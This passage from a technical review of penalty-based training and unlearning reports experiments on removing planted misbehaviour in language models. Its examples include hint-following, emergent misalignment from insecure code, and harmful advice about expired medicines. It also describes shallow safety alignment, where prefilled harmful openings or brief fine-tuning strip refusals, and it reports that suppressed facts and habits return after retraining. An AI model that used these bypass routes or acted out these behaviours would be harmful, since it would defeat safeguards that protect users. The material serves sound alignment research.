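| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitation of wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
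| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

With ordinary wrong answers, all three models scored lower than with GRPO alone, and the 3B model scored lower than it had before training. Plausible wrong answers raised scores slightly, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract reports an average gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but on the paper's scale 2.03 is the 7B model's lead over the version that imitated wrong solutions.

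An ablation on the untrained 7B model gives better evidence that plausibility matters. DPO with the full method raised the mathematics average from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the reward model's score for convincing reasoning, the average fell to 32.3. It fell to 27.0 when the generator no longer had to reach a wrong answer, a change that may have let correct solutions in among the rejected ones.

The reasoning in a wrong example should also lead to its wrong answer. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added artificial failures to groups in which every answer was right. Complete wrong solutions written by the model worked better than correct solutions with only the final answer changed. A uniform penalty on these altered solutions falls almost entirely on sound steps.

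*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) suggests basing penalties on the model's state instead. Its method penalizes failures more heavily when the model is still uncertain and has plausible alternatives, because a small change in its probabilities could then produce a right answer.

Wrong solutions can contain a lot of useful reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate mathematics solutions that a checker had marked wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three general reasoning tests was 44.5 before training, 51.4 after imitating right solutions and 66.2 after imitating wrong ones. Penalising whole solutions like these could suppress reasoning that helps on other tasks.

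Many of the mathematics failures may not have been wrong answers, though. When a language model sorted the 3,660 failures by type, it attributed 71% to problems with the evaluation, a category that covers faulty answer keys and misread answers.

A small student project tried penalising specific types of error in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The students used GPT-3.5 to write 200 wrong solutions of each of five types. They sampled eight answers per problem from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used GRPO to push it away from answers that resembled the wrong example. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, an answer could be reinforced for differing from the example, even if it was wrong in another way.

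| Type of error used in training | Accuracy on 200 problems |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 37.9 |
| Result close to the target but not equal to it | 42.2 |
| Arithmetic slip | 41.2 |
| Number used twice | 36.2 |
| Wrong sign in the last step | 33.8 |
| Stopping too early | 32.6 |

Near-misses again gave the best result, but with 200 problems each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 4.3-point gain could be chance. Using all five types together barely changed accuracy on a newer set of problems, from 30.9% to about 31%. The students did not report how often each type of error occurred before and after training on it, which would have tested step 3 directly.

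## What stays in the model after a behaviour is suppressed

Penalising a behaviour can have three results that are easy to confuse: the model stops showing the behaviour, it loses the ability behind it, or it does the right thing instead. Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model is trained not to give $64 as the original price. The model might leave the answer blank, which avoids the error, but it hasn't learned to divide by 0.8. Another model might answer $100, then go back to $64 after further training on something else, because it had learned the right answer without losing the wrong method.

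The four-step test for surface suppression uses only a model's answers, so it can fail to detect a method that the model retains but no longer uses. To find such a method, researchers train the model further and check whether the behaviour returns, or they examine the model's internal states.

### Planting a bad habit and removing it

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to follow misleading hints and then tried to remove the behaviour. The training set had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint was a statement that a researcher at MIT had given (E) as the answer, and others imitated grading code or an answer key. In the training answers, the reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through and ends with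 the hinted option.

They then compared several ways of removing the habit:

- Supervised training used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- Gradient ascent penalised 500 of the hint-following answers. The same runs also trained the model on right answers to questions without hints.
- GRPO used the 1,000 new questions, with four rollouts each. The right option earned +1, the planted option −1 and anything else −0.2.
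- PEARL, their own variant of GRPO, also trains the model to recover from half-finished misbehaviour.

Only gradient ascent comes close to negative-only training, and even there the training on right answers had five times the weight of the penalty.

The test used 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. The "follows hint" columns show how often a model switched to the planted option when the hint was present, as a percentage of the questions it got right without the hint.

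| | GPT-OSS: follows hint | GPT-OSS: right with hint | GPT-OSS: right without hint | Qwen: follows hint | Qwen: right with hint | Qwen: right without hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 53.8 |
| With the habit | 70.3 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 46.8 |
| Supervised training | 5.9 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 39.5 |
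| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

Gradient ascent reduced hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B, but the model still followed hints more often than it had before it was trained to do so.

Gradient ascent made Qwen3-4B follow hints less often than any other method did, but the model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. Random guessing would have got at least 10% right, because the questions had at most ten options. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, and He and colleagues note that gradient ascent made answers incoherent. Without hints, the same model still answered 39.5% correctly. All the correct answers in its training were to questions without hints, so it had no example of what to do when a hint appeared.

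GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B for a different reason. The model followed hints so often that its rollouts seldom differed in useful ways, which gave group-relative training little signal. A short round of supervised training before GRPO cut the rate of following hints to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was then only 40.8%.

The reward of −0.2 can give a wrong answer a large positive advantage in such groups. If three rollouts choose the planted option and the fourth chooses a different wrong one, the three each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73, the same as a lone right answer would get. PEARL avoids this by dropping answers that are neither right nor planted.

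In a check of 30 hinted questions, at most 7% of right answers after each method still came with reasoning in favour of the planted option, compared with 33% in the model with the habit.

### Recovering from half-finished misbehaviour

PEARL builds on a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that training models to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%, so a model can look safe just by learning to start with a refusal.

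As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples for six gradient steps raised its rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

On-policy penalties tend to leave a model likely to complete a harmful reply once someone else has started it. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time, and 90% of the replies that start this way are harmful. If training lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% and changes nothing else, harmful replies that start this way fall from 54% of all replies to 0.09%. But anyone who supplies the word "Sure" still gets a harmful reply 90% of the time. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts now contain that opening,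 so training hardly ever penalises what comes after it.

Qi and colleagues made the protection deeper by training on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead ordered the training as a staged curriculum. Its baseline method made each token from 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer about 27 times less likely, on average, than in the unaligned model, and the curriculum made each about 8,000 times less likely.

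PEARL applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Before training, the model with the bad habit answers each question 50 times, and the researchers keep the answers that choose the planted option. During training, they cut these answers off at random points, up to 256 tokens in. For each question, the model writes four continuations from the plain prompt and four from each of two of these shortened answers. A continuation that recovers and reaches the right option gets +1, and one that ends with the planted option gets −1. PEARL computes advantages separately for each starting point and trains only on the tokens in the continuations.

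PEARL therefore penalises mistakes in situations that the improved model would rarely reach on its own. A negative-only method could use the same starting points and leave out the rewards, but He and colleagues did not test one.

### Whether the habit returns

He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, in one test on more examples of following hints and in another on 6,000 ordinary mathematics and programming solutions, as a developer might when adapting a model to a new purpose. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed hints. Supervised recovery is training on written corrections that start from the same kind of unfinished answers that PEARL uses.

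| Method | Before further training | After 500 hint-following examples | After 2,000 hint-following examples | After 6,000 ordinary solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

The ordinary solutions are the better test of what the model kept, because they contain no hints and could not have taught the habit again. The rate of following hints roughly doubled under every method tested. Some of this may be the model's older tendency, since the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1% of hints.

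Supervised recovery was no more durable than plain supervised training, so unfinished answers alone don't explain PEARL's advantage. Letting the model work out its own recovery may matter more. However, PEARL also used three times as many rollouts as GRPO and handled other wrong answers differently, and He and colleagues did not separate these factors on this task.

The results for Qwen3-4B are less favourable to PEARL. After training on 500 hint-following examples, PEARL was level with supervised training, but after 2,000, supervised training held up better. After training on ordinary solutions, all the methods tested ended between 4.0% and 5.2%, including the failed GRPO model, which had started at 74.8%. Ordinary training had removed most of a habit that GRPO had left in place, so the low rates in this test are little evidence of how durable the earlier methods' effects are.

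He et al. report no exact figures for gradient ascent in these tests. They say that further training on hint-following examples made the model's answers coherent again, and that it followed hints more often as the number of examples grew. The incoherence had hidden the habit of following hints but had not stopped it from returning.

### A behaviour with no single trigger

The other misbehaviour occurred without a hint. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. For instance, it suggested expired medicines to a bored user. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned.

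The supervised, GRPO and PEARL runs used 500 general safety questions, and both GRPO and PEARL started with a short round of supervised training. One version of gradient ascent penalised the insecure code and the other penalised the model's own harmful answers, and both versions also trained on clean examples. The researchers then trained every model on insecure code again. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, and its first row is the original model, which had never had the problem.

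| Method | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Supervised training | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 32.1 | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Penalising the code that had caused the harmful answers reduced their number, but penalising the answers themselves did not. Further training on insecure code then lowered the rate of harmful answers from 32.1% to 12.7%, although it raised the rate in the other models. Part of the 32.1% may therefore have been broken text that the judge counted as harmful.

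If correction had only hidden the behaviour, we would expect further training to bring it back faster than the original model learns it. After 18,000 examples, every corrected model was less misaligned than the original model trained on the same code. Correction therefore gave some lasting resistance, even when it was done with gradient ascent.

PEARL's lead partly reflects its larger number of rollouts. In a comparison without the initial supervised training, GRPO with eight rollouts per question gave misaligned answers 3.2% of the time after 18,000 examples. The rate was 1.5% for GRPO with 24 rollouts and 0.1% for PEARL with the same total of 24. The judge model that scored these answers had also supplied the rewards, but three other judge models also rated PEARL's answers as rarely misaligned.

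### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning research has the longest record of suppressed material coming back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) distinguishes hidden information from removed information. For example, if a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and training then removes that fact, the resulting weights should match, apart from random variation, those of a model that had first learned 1949 and then gone through the same training. If the weights still depend on which year the model first learned, the fact is only hidden.

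One test divides the unlearned facts into two groups, chosen so that the facts in one can't be inferred from those in the other. Researchers retrain the model on the first group and measure its accuracy on the second. This retraining cannot teach the facts in the second group, so any that the model recovers must have still been in its weights. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the second group divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same retraining.

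Every method left a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. Gradient ascent with a retain loss was one of these methods, but it left a recovery rate below 35% for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the multiple-choice test, so a rate this low may mean almost nothing was left.

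This difference weakens some other evidence of successful removal. He and colleagues also planted their behaviours by fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did with the invented authors in their tests of NPO. Habits from a model's original training may be harder to remove.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to forget scientific abstracts and program code over 100 successive requests. They then briefly retrained it on the same material.

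| Method and learning rate | Forgotten data: after unlearning | Forgotten data: after retraining | Other data: after unlearning | Other data: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the data to be forgotten and 65.5% on the rest. Retraining used the forgotten data, so the return to 80.0% on that data could be new learning. But accuracy on the other data, which was not used in retraining, also rose, from 6.2% to 65.0%. So at the lower learning rate, gradient ascent had blocked the model's abilities without destroying them. At the higher rate, the loss was lasting, but it affected everything the model could do.

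Xu, Yue and colleagues found one combination that came closer to lasting, targeted removal. It used gradient ascent, a retain loss and a way of choosing which weights to change. Accuracy on the forgotten data fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after retraining. But the retraining used unrelated text, which is a much weaker test, and accuracy on the other data had dropped by 14 points.

Other studies find that forgotten material returns easily. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly relearned what they had lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that training on harmless text can bring back forgotten content even when the text contains none of it, and attributes this mainly to similar sentence structure in the two.

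Recovery attempts can also overstate what a model has kept. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes attacks that optimise a prompt numerically until the model produces the forgotten answer. These attacks are powerful enough to make a model output facts it never learned.

With some newer methods, less of the forgotten material returns when the model is retrained. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of the five topics it had forgotten. After 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) applied NPO with an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. During retraining on a tenth of the forgotten data, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the data. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect how much stays in the model, even with the same loss.

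### What changes inside the network

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an MLP block that works somewhat like a store of facts. The block holds many value vectors, which are the same for every input, and computes a coefficient for each input that sets how strongly to use each vector. A penalty could change the value vectors or only the coefficients.

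Hong, Zou and colleagues tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used DPO or gradient ascent with a retain loss to make the models unlearn well-known subjects such as Harry Potter. Then they put back parts of the original model, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the outputs returned to normal on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

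Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, gave more than 0.9. Unlearning had mainly changed how the models used their stored vectors. The high scores may be inflated, because the restored coefficients came from a model that had not unlearned the subject and could have carried over part of the answer. The near-zero scores don't have this problem, and they show that changes to the value vectors did not cause the suppression.

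*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in the hidden states, which barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. The last stage of a model can become insensitive to a fact that the hidden states still contain, so that almost no trace of it reaches the output. This proves that a model can stop expressing a fact without losing it, but not that penalties never remove anything, since training can change the earlier layers too.

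In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) score how much of a fact unlearning removes from a model's hidden states. They copy a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original and check whether the original can still produce the fact. They then repeat this with a hidden state from a model that was never trained on the fact. Suppose that, at one layer, the state from the model never trained on the fact lowers the answer's log-probability by 2, and the state from the unlearned model lowers it by 0.5. The unlearned model has then lost a quarter of the information at that layer. The final score is an average across layers, with more weight on those that hold more of the fact.

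A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the model is like one that never learned it. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had seen half of the material and got values between 0.46 and 0.50. In a comparison of 20 measures, theirs was the best at distinguishing models that had the knowledge from models that didn't.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why suppressed behaviour returns quickly. Unlearning mostly alters the directions in which hidden states vary most, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes in directions with less variation last longer, so the paper's method targets those directions.

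These studies examined facts, refusals or planted habits. None trained a model with NSR on its own failed reasoning and then tested whether the old errors came back.

### Text a model has seen only as a bad example

A penalty can also add information to a model. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed this by using DPO to train Pythia-160M, a very small model, on random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. The model learned to prefer new random passwords over 2,560 listed ones when the password followed the word "regular". Each listed password appeared 60 times in training.

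Roger then taught the model to write 95% of the listed passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO training continued. The other 5% had appeared only as rejected answers. At its best point, the model gave the tokens of that 5% a probability of about 4.3% each after "reverse", which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. This made a whole password about seven times as likely as under random guessing, but still far too unlikely to appear in practice.

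The effect was consistent over eight runs, but it disappeared without the two cue words or when Roger did not freeze half of the network during the first DPO phase. The training also used preference pairs rather than negative examples alone.

Training on penalties alone could still leave information about the penalised text in the model. To make one random string less likely than all the others, a model has to store something that identifies it. The risk is greatest when the penalised examples come from a fixed list containing text the model could not have written, such as a leaked password. Failed rollouts come from the model itself, so penalising them gives it little that it could not already produce.
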